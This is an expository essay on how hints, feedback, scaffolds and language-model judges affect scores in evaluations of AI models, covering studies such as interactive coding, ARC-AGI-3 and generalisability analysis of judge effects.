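Researchers have given language models help during tests in several ways, mostly without reference to the work on children. Some studies compare a model's scores with and without a hint. Others count hints, as Campione and Brown did, or reveal a solution piece by piece until the model can finish it. An early example, Cybench (2024), scored models on hacking exercises, first on each whole task without guidance and then on the same task split into guided steps.

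Language models usually score higher with help. It is harder to tell whether a hint improved a model's reasoning or just gave it part of the answer.

### An interviewer that knows the solution

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, used a language model as the examiner. They took 55 programming tasks from a benchmark called DevAI, which divides each task into requirements that depend on one another. In one task, the model has to load a collection of tweets, clean the text, turn the words into numbers, train a program to recognise positive and negative tweets, and save its accuracy to a file. A requirement counts only if the model has also met everything it depends on:

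score = requirements met along with all their prerequisites ÷ total requirements

The five requirements in the tweet task form a chain, so a mistake at one step also causes the later steps to fail. A single hint that fixes the only mistake raises the score from 2/5 to 5/5 if the mistake is at the third step, but from 4/5 to 5/5 if it is at the last. The gain therefore depends on where the mistake is, as well as on how well the model uses the hint.

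The model being tested first writes a complete solution, and a computer runs it. A second model, the "interviewer", reads the code, any error messages, the requirements and a reference solution, and writes a hint. The first model rewrites its whole solution, and the exchange continues until the interviewer accepts the solution or the rounds run out. The interviewer is instructed to give the smallest useful hint, raise one problem at a time, and start with requirements that other requirements depend on.

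Experts rated 100 of these hints, 20 for each of five models, at an average of 4.32 out of 5. However, a hint can be very useful because it gives away the answer. In one published example, the interviewer's hint to OpenAI's o3-mini gave the function to call and the exact names of the dataset and configuration to load. It also included a request for comments in the code, although the interviewer's instructions allowed only one issue per hint.

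The hints changed how the models compared. o4-mini started badly on some kinds of task but finished ahead of all the others. GPT-4.1-mini with hints only matched GPT-4o-mini without them, although it scores 24 per cent to GPT-4o-mini's 9 on SWE-bench, an ordinary coding benchmark. Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini is poor at using feedback over several turns. The limit on output length may also explain the result. The models had to reproduce the entire program after every hint in at most 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), so a model that writes long programs could have reached the limit before finishing.

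These results came from sessions with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer. When GPT-4o-mini was the interviewer, with the same instructions, tasks and reference solutions, most models gained only a little, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with hints than without. An automated tester's skill at explaining therefore affects the score, just as a human examiner's does.

All the models improved most on requirements that involved datasets or the software environment, often because they had not known where to find a recent dataset. The hint is realistic, since a colleague would supply that information in real work, but the resulting improvement is little evidence about the models' reasoning. The study compared guided solutions with unguided ones, so some of the gains may come from correcting mistakes that the models would have fixed if simply asked to try again.

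### Hints from a person

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a person give the hints. Their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, has a model act as an intern at a simulated company, where it must find files, question colleagues and finish several pieces of work. The model's score is the share of checkpoints it passes. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.24 without hints and 0.83 with them.

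Fu and colleagues describe two of these tasks in detail. In the first, GPT-4o had to plan an advertising campaign within a budget, using a map of where the target customers lived. It scored 0.31 alone and 0.62 when the person supplied the correct population figures, so that it did not have to read them off the map. It scored 0.85 when the person instead suggested treating the task as a knapsack problem (choosing items with different costs and values to get the most value from a fixed budget), and 1.00 with both hints.

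Testing each hint separately showed that GPT-4o had more trouble choosing the right method than reading the map. It could evidently carry out the method once it was told which one to use.

The second task was to plan a team event. GPT-4o scored 0.17 alone and 0.72 after the person supplied the valid dates and the necessary files. Two further hints, about which data to use and how to search for the best plan, did not change the score because the model kept making errors in the final calculations. A tester who only counted hints would record three and miss that two had no effect. The valid dates were also part of what the model was supposed to work out, so some of the gain came directly from the person.

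The final scores on these two tasks average 0.86, slightly above the reported 0.83. Either figure is a large improvement, but the result comes from one model and very few tasks.

It is hard to compare how much help a model gets from a list of population figures and from the name of a method. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common unit, "expert bits", for the amount of information a human expert had to supply for a model to complete a task. For example, an expert who picks the best of eight possible next steps supplies at most three bits. This makes different kinds of help easier to add up, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is. A hint as short as the word "knapsack" nearly tripled GPT-4o's score.

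### A hint that suited one model

The largest recent gain comes from a simulated workshop. In *Memphis* (2026), Ahmed and Khalil asked models to direct two simulated workers in Cairo to make as many USB desk lamps as possible for 7,000 Egyptian pounds. The simulation was based on a real attempt in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers for five shifts and produced two lamps.

In the simulation, Sol averaged 1.0 lamp without help and 9.2 with a one-page note of the kind a previous manager might leave. The note covered where to buy parts, how to make the lamp heads and which electrician could wire them. The 95 per cent intervals don't overlap (0.0 to 2.6 lamps without the note and 7.4 to 11.2 with it), so the effect is clear even though each average comes from only five trials. Every trial started afresh, so practice can't explain the difference.

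Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 lamps without the note and 4.6 with it, over 15 trials each. Opus did better than Sol without the note but much worse with it. A tester who measured learning ability by the gain would conclude that Sol is more than three times as good a learner as Opus.

However, Ahmed and Khalil had revised the note twice while testing Sol, adding advice about Sol's mistakes. Opus had a different problem. In 22 of the 27 trials where it made fewer than nine lamps, it had not bought enough stands, and the note only warned that stands were scarce, without suggesting where else to look for them. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that the note may help Sol more than other models. Sol also played the workers and shops and counted the finished lamps, which could have favoured it too.

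Hints written without a particular model in mind are fairer in this respect. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects puzzles that people posted online, some with hints from their setters. In one part of the collection, 40 puzzles had hints. Removing the hints lowered Sol's accuracy on those puzzles by 10.5 points and Opus's by 15.0. Most of the loss came from puzzles with at least two hints. Opus seemed to benefit slightly more this time, so the order in *Memphis* probably reflects the note more than a general ability to use help.

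The researchers also reran 215 puzzles that had never had hints, to see how much scores change by chance. Overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and a similar number changed the other way. Such changes cancel out less well in a small set, so at the same rate, a score on 40 puzzles would typically shift by about 5 points by chance. Opus's loss is about three times that and Sol's about twice, so the hints very likely helped both models, but the difference between their losses could easily be luck.

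### How much of a solution a model needs

If a tester reveals more and more of a solution, one would expect a model's chance of success to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, found this S-shaped pattern in 100 mathematics problems. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, let it complete the rest 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. They then fitted a formula from educational testing:

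chance of success = b + (1 − b) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(p + μ)))

Here p is the share of the solution revealed, b is the chance of success by guessing, k sets how steep the curve is, and μ is higher for a more capable model or an easier problem. This is the Rasch formula with added parameters for guessing and steepness. If b is 0, k is 12 and μ is −0.5, the model has a 5 per cent chance of success after seeing a quarter of the solution, 50 per cent after half, and 95 per cent after three quarters. Most of the improvement comes in the middle, probably where the revealed part first includes the crucial step.

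Li and colleagues wanted this formula for training. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so they used the curve to find the hint length that would give it an even chance of success. After three or four rounds of adjustment, success rates were close to 50 per cent, which is good evidence that the curve has predictive value. This hint length could also serve as a test score. If one model has an even chance after seeing 20 per cent of a solution and another needs 60 per cent, the first needs less help with that problem.

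The top of the curve is less informative than it looks, because the hint is the beginning of a solution and a model that has seen nearly all of it may only have to copy the last line. The formula also assumes that more help never hurts the model's performance.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hint Tuning* that a model can often solve a problem with a short hint and fail with a longer one. They took one model's long chain of reasoning about a competition problem and cut it wherever the model paused to check itself, with phrases like "let me verify". They then gave a second model the first piece, then the first two pieces, and so on. The "minimum effective hint" was the smallest number of pieces with which the second model got the right answer. Success with one length of hint meant success with every longer one on only 25 to 32 per cent of problems.

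The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues used tidy solutions of about five steps, while the chains of reasoning in *Hint Tuning* included doubts and repeated checks, which may have misled the model there. Li and colleagues also averaged 100 attempts at each length, whereas the definition of the minimum effective hint treats each length as either a success or a failure. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten lengths will succeed at all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the apparent switching between success and failure across lengths.

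Stopping at the first success causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem however much help it gets. If it makes one attempt with each of 25 hint lengths, it has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would then record the hint used in the first success as the minimum effective one, although it had no effect. Any count of hints until the first right answer has this weakness, including the counts used with children. With a model, the tester can check by giving the same hint to many fresh copies of it.

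Some hints do harm, though. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a Qwen3 model that had to retrieve six facts from a database. Without hints, it copied search terms such as "active" exactly from its instructions. With hints, it began to capitalise them, apparently because it assumed that databases store them that way, and the searches failed. It also stopped looking up sample values to check its assumptions. A tester who assumes that help can only raise a score would probably attribute this failure to the model's weakness.

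### Feedback after a wrong answer

In the experiments with partial solutions, the model gets help before it answers. A tester using graduated prompts instead waits for a mistake and responds to it. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports a measure close to Campione and Brown's count of hints. One language model tutored another, giving it up to five hints on a maths problem and stopping when the answer was right. In most languages the second model needed about two hints on average. It needed the fewest in German and did not improve in Telugu, a language it seems to know poorly. The count therefore partly measured how well the model knew the language, as it would for a child who doesn't know the word "rotate".

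In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how fully models use good feedback. They gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and sometimes a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation.

The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below the level they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. In most of the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, the feedback was clear and correct, but the model did not apply it. Jiang and colleagues examined the models' confidence, the length of the reasoning and the familiarity of the topic, but none of these explained why the models fell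 short.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations mattered, by giving some models only the message "The answer is wrong!" On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3 per cent of the problems with full explanations, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than with the bare message, so the explanations clearly helped. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the difference was only 10.6 points, and the final score with explanations was 96.5 per cent.

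The high GPQA score is not very impressive, because each question has four options and a model that never repeated a wrong choice would be right by the fourth attempt without any reasoning. But models often returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions. Some of the "friction" seems to be this repetition, since accuracy rose when the researchers took many answers from a model and threw out those it had already tried, though it stayed below the level they had calculated as possible.

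These models are well over a year old. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a newer one and used a better control. They took 500 difficult requests, most of them about programming or mathematics, with good answers from OpenAI's o3. A language model then planted an error in each answer in four different ways. It might, for example, remove a condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of feedback. They corrected the planted error in the following percentages of cases:

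| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is an error | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the error is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to correct it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

More explicit feedback helped more, and the weaker model benefited most. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6 per cent of the errors with full feedback, but it corrected 86.3 per cent without any (first row), so a tester who saw only the higher figure could overestimate how well it uses feedback. Gemini had also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

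A language model grading the results could miss much of the improvement that help produces unless it knows what to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had corrected the error only with feedback. They showed the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro the revisions made with and without feedback and asked it which was better, without pointing out the error. It chose the corrected version only 54.6 per cent of the time.

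### Clever Hans and the hint that contains the answer

*HintMR* (2026) reports one of the largest effects of help. On one mathematics benchmark, a small model solved no problems alone and 44.8 per cent with hints from a larger model. It is unclear how much of that success should be credited to each model.

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly changed their posture when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. Hans usually got the answer wrong if the questioner didn't know it.

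*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), drawing on the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, warns that people who prompt a model repeatedly may unintentionally influence its answers. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers is telling the model when to change its answer. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and his colleagues, proposes using outside programs to check a model's plans. A program doesn't give the unintentional cues a person might, but its error messages can still contain a large part of the answer.

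The objection that help may give away the answer is strongest when a tester reports only the score after help. Rontogiannis and colleagues' interviewer had the solution and sometimes passed on details, so a high final score may partly reflect what the interviewer supplied. The objection is weaker against graduated prompts, which are meant to end by giving the solution away, because a learner who needs the last hint gets a low score. But this scoring works only if the early hints are as vague as the tester thinks they are.

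Vague hints are difficult to write. In an experiment with human learners, *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) compared hints that a language model had planned in advance with hints that it adapted to each response. Learners answered 6.36 questions out of 10 without hints, 7.61 with planned hints and 7.88 with adapted ones. They reported that 15 per cent of the planned hints and 18 per cent of the adapted ones gave away the answer. Adapted hints were slightly more effective, but the leaked answers may explain some of the difference.

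A filter like the one in *Feedback Friction* stops only the most obvious leaks of the answer. Feedback such as "there are 17 boxes of 24 apples, so multiply" leaves the model very little to do, even without the final answer.

Better controls replace the hint with something else. The simplest is a bare retry, in which the model gets another attempt but no new information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a version of this by asking models to improve an answer without any feedback. Telling the model "The answer is wrong!" is a slightly different control because it does give information, and on a question with two options it reveals the correct answer. Subtracting the effect of this message from the effect of the hint shows how much the explanation adds.

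An irrelevant hint, like a neutral message, controls for extra text and reasoning. Ahmed and Khalil compared their page of advice with no page. They could also have given some copies a page of the same length about managing a different project. For puzzles, a tester could swap the hints, so that each model gets a hint written for a different puzzle. If the swapped hints help almost as much as the right ones, the content of the hints accounts for little of the improvement.

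Pfungst's control would also suit an automated interviewer. Researchers could take away the interviewer's reference solution and see whether its hints still help. If they don't, the interviewer had probably been passing on the solution. Even if the hints still help, a capable model may have worked out the answer itself and passed that on, so the control is less conclusive here than it was in Pfungst's experiments.

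The most convincing control is a transfer problem, because an answer leaked from the first problem won't solve it. Trainee-Bench includes something close to a transfer problem. After a first day of work, the models got feedback on each checkpoint they had missed and wrote notes for themselves. On the second day they did the same kinds of task with new names, files and numbers. GPT-4o's score on hard tasks rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and its score on easy tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

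According to Fu and colleagues, the models often failed at a different step on the second day from the one the notes addressed. The small changes may also be due to chance, since the second day's scores were compared with the first day's and not with those of copies that did the second day's tasks without notes. Still, hints on the current task raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while feedback on earlier tasks made almost no difference. It would be useful to know whether GPT-4o could plan a second advertising campaign alone after being told to treat the first as a knapsack problem.

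### Two models with the same unaided score

These controls can change what a hint count means. In an invented example, two models, A and B, each solve 8 of 20 puzzles without help. For the other 12, a program gives hints from a list of four, which runs from "look at the puzzle again" to a complete worked solution.

Model A solves nine of the 12 after the first hint and three after the second, so it uses 15 hints. Model B solves two after the second hint, four after the third and six only after the worked solution, so it uses 40. Their unaided scores are equal, but A looks like a much better learner.

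The tester then gives the 12 puzzles to fresh copies of each model, which get no hints but are asked up to four times to try again. Copies of A solve ten puzzles on average, and copies of B solve one. Model A evidently could already solve most of these puzzles but had made careless mistakes, so it needed another attempt much more than a hint. Model B remained stuck on nearly all of them even with more attempts.

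Finally, the tester gives the copies 12 new puzzles with the same rules, leaving the earlier conversation in their context. Copies of A solve six on average if they had received hints and five if they had only been asked to try again. For B, the figures are nine and four. Hints therefore led to one more solved puzzle for A and five more for B, so the model that used more hints also learned more from them.

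Still, someone who can easily check answers and run the model again may prefer A, which usually finds the right answer in a few attempts. B would be better for someone who wants to explain a job once and then hand over many similar ones, provided that the explanation stays in its context. Both would have chosen A if they had gone by the hint counts alone, 15 against 40.

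## Interactive benchmarks and what happens when the tester is replaced

In an interactive benchmark, the model chooses what to ask or try and the tester responds, whereas in the experiments with hints the tester chose what information the model received. The tester can be a program that follows written rules or a language model that has to interpret each question before answering. Both automate the examiner's job, as Legg and Hutter hoped, but they distort scores in different ways.

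### A program that answers queries

Programming contests have long used automatic testers. In most problems, a contestant's program reads all the data and prints an answer. In an interactive problem, a judging program called an interactor reveals some of the data only in reply to the contestant's program's queries. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 interactive problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder and from two student competitions.

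In one example, the interactor hides a row of eight digits, each 0 or 1, and the program has to find the third zero. It may ask for the sum of any stretch of digits. If the first four add up to 2, two of them are zeros, so the third zero must be in the second half. If the fifth and sixth digits also add up to 2, neither is a zero, and one more query shows whether the answer is the seventh or the eighth. A program that asks about one digit at a time may need seven queries, and it fails if the interaction budget allows only three.

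The model being tested writes a program once, and that program, not the model, sends the queries in this exchange. InteractBench is therefore a static test by the standards of dynamic assessment, because it measures whether a model can plan a good series of queries in advance, not whether it can learn from the answers.

The researchers needed interactors they could run on their own computers. Where the contest organisers had not published any, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted them from the problem statements. The researchers then ran 45 programs against each draft: 15 that the official site had accepted, 15 that it had rejected, and 15 they had altered to contain errors, such as too many queries. They kept an interactor only if it gave the right verdict on all 45. Human experts had to step in on 31 problems.

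As a further check, the researchers submitted five model-written programs per problem to the official sites, where the sites allowed it, and compared the verdicts. Five programs are too few to test a single interactor well, since one that was wrong about one program in ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of agreeing with the official site on all five. But a fault that affected many interactors would show up over hundreds of problems. The 45 earlier programs are a stronger test of each interactor, and few human examiners are checked as thoroughly.

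Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, drafted the interactors and also got the best results of the 16 model configurations tested. They solved 55 and 54 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, while the next best solved 33 per cent. A model might do better when the interactor is based on the same misreading of a problem as its own. The checks make this an unlikely explanation for a lead of more than 20 points, but testing with interactors drafted by other models would settle the question.

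A fixed program also makes no allowance for why a model fails. Of Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts, 62 per cent gave a wrong answer, 12 per cent broke the rules on format and 12 per cent ran out of queries. By contrast, in 40 per cent of the failures of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the program hung until the time ran out. Li and colleagues suspect that the model often mistook the task for an ordinary problem and never started sending queries. A human examiner would notice this and explain the format. The interactor only records a failure, so the overall score mixes poor reasoning with a misunderstanding of the test.

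### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzle benchmark, has the model interact with the test directly. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The first level is easy, so that players can find out how the game works, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The game gives no hints after a failure, but its designers built some teaching into the order of the levels.

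The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The model's score for that level is:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The formula in the foundation's report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent. But the report also gives the maximum as 115 per cent, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a scaffold for these games, states that the official scoring program applies the limit after squaring.

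Squaring penalises wasted actions heavily. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent. The foundation stops a run at that point to save money.

Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and a model finishes only the first three, in 10, 20 and 12 actions. Its level scores are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.69. The levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so the score for the game is (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.69) ÷ 15, or 0.24. Perfect play on those three levels would earn 6/15, or 0.40.

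*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking is not penalised, because only actions in the game count. A model may work through hundreds of possible moves before making one. A score of 100 per cent therefore means the model needed about as few actions as people did, but it may have done far more computation per action than any person would.

The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by people, but a game qualified if two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. A typical person might well get stuck in some of the games. The human baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it, so models are compared with the people who did relatively well.

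### The same games with a different scaffold

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score, 7.78 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the scaffold.

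Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra did not have to work out the same things repeatedly, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

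The adapter affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard scaffold. She also corrects a comparison that many news outlets had printed, including her own, between Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter and Sol's 7.8 per cent without it. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8.

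OpenAI had a commercial interest in the adapter and had already argued for it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled GPT-5.6's scores. Still, ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's main point.

By December the gap between scaffolds was still wide. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores, in per cent:

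| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Astra leads Argon by 20.5 points on the standard scaffold and by 2.5 points with an adapter. Fable leads on the standard scaffold, but that doesn't show which model would do best if each ran as its developer intended.

The choice of scaffold raises the dispute about equal treatment again. A standard scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions hurt a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than one that writes good notes. An adapter lets each model work in the way that suits it, but different models then follow different procedures. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is better than choosing one.

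The foundation originally planned to keep all scaffolds out of its official results, because people can build solutions into them. In one early experiment, researchers built scaffolds after studying three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent with such a scaffold. On another, it scored 0 with or without the scaffold. These results are a good reason to exclude scaffolds designed for the benchmark, but a weaker reason to exclude a general setting that customers also use.

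Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They report 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models. That figure is hard to compare with the official ones because the public games are easier. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with the second model and kept the better result, which can only raise the overall score.

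In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. His agents tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out, which they could still read after the context filled up. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, so whatever it learned about them was in the context and the files.

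In all these results, the tester was a game program that treated every model alike. The large differences came from the scaffold, the choice of games and the rules for repeating a run, all of which people set before play began.

### A language model as judge

A fixed program can answer only queries whose form its author anticipated. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets models ask questions in ordinary language, so it uses another language model as the judge. It tests six models, including Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on three tasks with a judge, and also has them play poker and a trust game against one another without one. Newer models have since superseded all six, so the scores matter less now than what happened when the judge changed.

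The first task uses 46 situation puzzles, which are short stories with a missing explanation. In one, a rude child knocks a man over near a primary school and then taunts him, and the man is delighted. The model being tested, called the player, has to find out why. The answer is that the child threatened him by asking which class he was in, and the man, who was nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

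The player has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a question or propose an explanation. The judge, Grok-4.1-fast, has the correct explanation and answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". "Both" means that parts of the question are true and parts are false. When the player proposes an explanation, the judge replies only that it is correct or incorrect.

No model solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14, GPT-5-mini eight and Qwen3-max two. The extra questions helped Gemini, which had solved eight with five rounds, but the weaker models improved little or not at all.

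The restricted replies limit how much the judge can give away, but the judge still has to decide what counts as correct. In one published exchange, the puzzle is about a man who has slept between his two brothers since childhood and who, after one dies, kills the other. The player explained that the man could not sleep without a body on each side and had put the dead brother on the empty side. The judge rejected this because the player had not said that the man cut the body in two. Three rounds later, the player added that detail and the judge accepted the explanation. A more lenient judge could reasonably have accepted the first explanation, and a slightly stricter one might have used up the player's remaining rounds.

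### Questions compared with repeated attempts

The second task has 52 hard mathematics problems. The judge, again Grok-4.1-fast, has a worked solution, and the player can ask it whether an intermediate claim is true. Grok-4.1-fast solved 77 per cent of the problems, GPT-5-mini 73 per cent and Kimi-k2 35 per cent.

Yue and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling, in which a model writes several separate solutions and gets credit if any is right. They gave each model as many attempts as would use about the same number of tokens as its exchange with the judge, which was eight for Qwen3-max and one for Grok-4.1-fast. Accuracy was roughly 20 to 50 per cent lower than with the judge, and the researchers concluded that repeated sampling can underestimate what models can do.

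However, an interactive test can give the model more information than repeated sampling does, even when both use the same number of tokens. A reply chosen from four options can carry up to two bits about the hidden answer. If the model asks 19 questions and uses the last round to answer, the judge can supply up to 38 bits. The real amount is smaller because some replies are predictable. If the model expects "no" nine times out of ten and "yes" otherwise, each reply carries about half a bit on average. Repeated sampling gives the model no information while it works. The scoring does select the correct attempt, but with eight attempts this adds at most three bits.

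One published exchange shows how much a single reply can help. The problem starts with a list containing an odd number of different whole numbers. Each day, the solver replaces two of the numbers with their sum and the negative of their sum, and the question is how many starting lists can't become all zeros in the time allowed. After five other questions, the player asked whether success is possible exactly when the list contains zero or a pair of opposites, such as 5 and −5. The judge said yes. That left only a short piece of counting, and the player answered correctly in the next round.

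The player deserves credit for thinking of this condition, but a mathematician working alone would have had to prove it or risk being wrong, and here the judge removed that risk. The higher scores therefore show that models can use true statements about a solution, but not that repeated sampling underestimates how well they reason alone. A fairer comparison would add a group that submits full solutions for up to 20 rounds and is told only "correct" or "incorrect". The difference in scores between that group and the one that asks questions would measure the value of being able to check individual steps.

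### Replacing the judge

In the third task, the player must rebuild a web page that it can't see. The judge in the main experiment was Qwen-VL-Max, a model that can read images. It wrote a short description of the page from a screenshot, answered one yes-or-no question per round about how the player's version differed, and scored the final version on layout, components, style, text and polish.

Twenty rounds of questions improved the scores only slightly. Grok-4.1-fast gained the most, rising from 53.19 with one round to 57.12 with twenty, and Kimi-k2 gained almost nothing. Replacing the judge had a much larger effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was used for all three roles, Grok-4.1-fast fell from 57.22 to 31.28, a drop more than six times its gain from the questions. The scores fell less with a third judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

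The judge mattered less in mathematics, where it had a written solution to compare claims with. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 60 and 69 per cent of the problems, depending on the judge, and Kimi-k2 between 33 and 38 per cent. DeepSeek-v3.2's score varied more, from 18 problems with one judge to 25 with another. With its least favourable judge, it did no better than Kimi-k2 did with a favourable one. In the situation puzzles, too, changing the judge changed the scores but seldom the models' ranking.

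Yue and colleagues conclude that a single judge is a reasonable basis for comparing models, and that future versions should report how much the judge matters. That is mostly fair, but the best mathematics result came from Grok-4.1-fast, which was also the judge. A model might interpret its own wording more easily or be more likely to accept its own mistakes. The experiments that replaced the judge in the mathematics and puzzle tasks did not include Grok as a player, so they can't rule out either effect.

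### Generalisability theory with eight scores

With several judges, researchers can examine more than whether the ranking stayed the same. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, splits the variation in scores by cause. Unlike classical test theory, which has a single error term, it separates, for example, the error due to a strict judge from the error due to a judge who is strict only with some test-takers.

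The web page task provides a small example, with four models and two judges:

| Tested model | Judged by Qwen-VL-Max | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.06 | 42.20 | 50.13 | 15.86 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 57.22 | 31.28 | 44.25 | 25.94 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 | 42.67 | 23.66 |
| Qwen3-max | 52.64 | 30.40 | 41.52 | 22.24 |
| Average | 55.61 | 33.68 | 44.64 | 21.93 |

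The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the judge + remainder

The remainder is whatever the first three terms don't explain. It includes chance and any tendency of a judge to suit one model better than another.

The models' scores drop by different amounts from one judge to the other, ranging from 15.86 to 25.94, with a variance of 18.67. If one judge were simply stricter, every model would drop by the same amount. Because each drop is the difference between two scores, it contains two remainders, and the variance of a single remainder is half of 18.67, or 9.34.

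The next part is the variance from real differences between models. The models' averages have a variance of 14.64, but some of this comes from the remainders. Averaging over two judges halves the remainder's variance to 4.67, and subtracting this from 14.64 leaves 9.97.

The same method gives the variance between judges. Their averages, 55.61 and 33.68, have a variance of 240.35. Each is an average over four models, so the remainder contributes a quarter of 9.34, or 2.33. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 238.0 between judges, about 24 times the variance between models.

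These three numbers give two coefficients, which run from 0 to 1 like an ordinary reliability. The first applies when the same judge tests every model and only their relative standing matters. The judge's strictness then affects all the models equally and drops out:

relative standing = 9.97 ÷ (9.97 + 9.34) = 0.52

The second applies when a reader wants to take a score at face value, without knowing whether the judge was strict:

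absolute level = 9.97 ÷ (9.97 + 9.34 + 238.0) = 0.04

With a coefficient of 0.04, a score on its own provides almost no information about the model. If one laboratory tested Qwen3-max with the first judge and reported 52.64, and another tested GPT-5-mini with the second and reported 42.20, Qwen3-max would seem ten points better, although GPT-5-mini scored higher with each judge.

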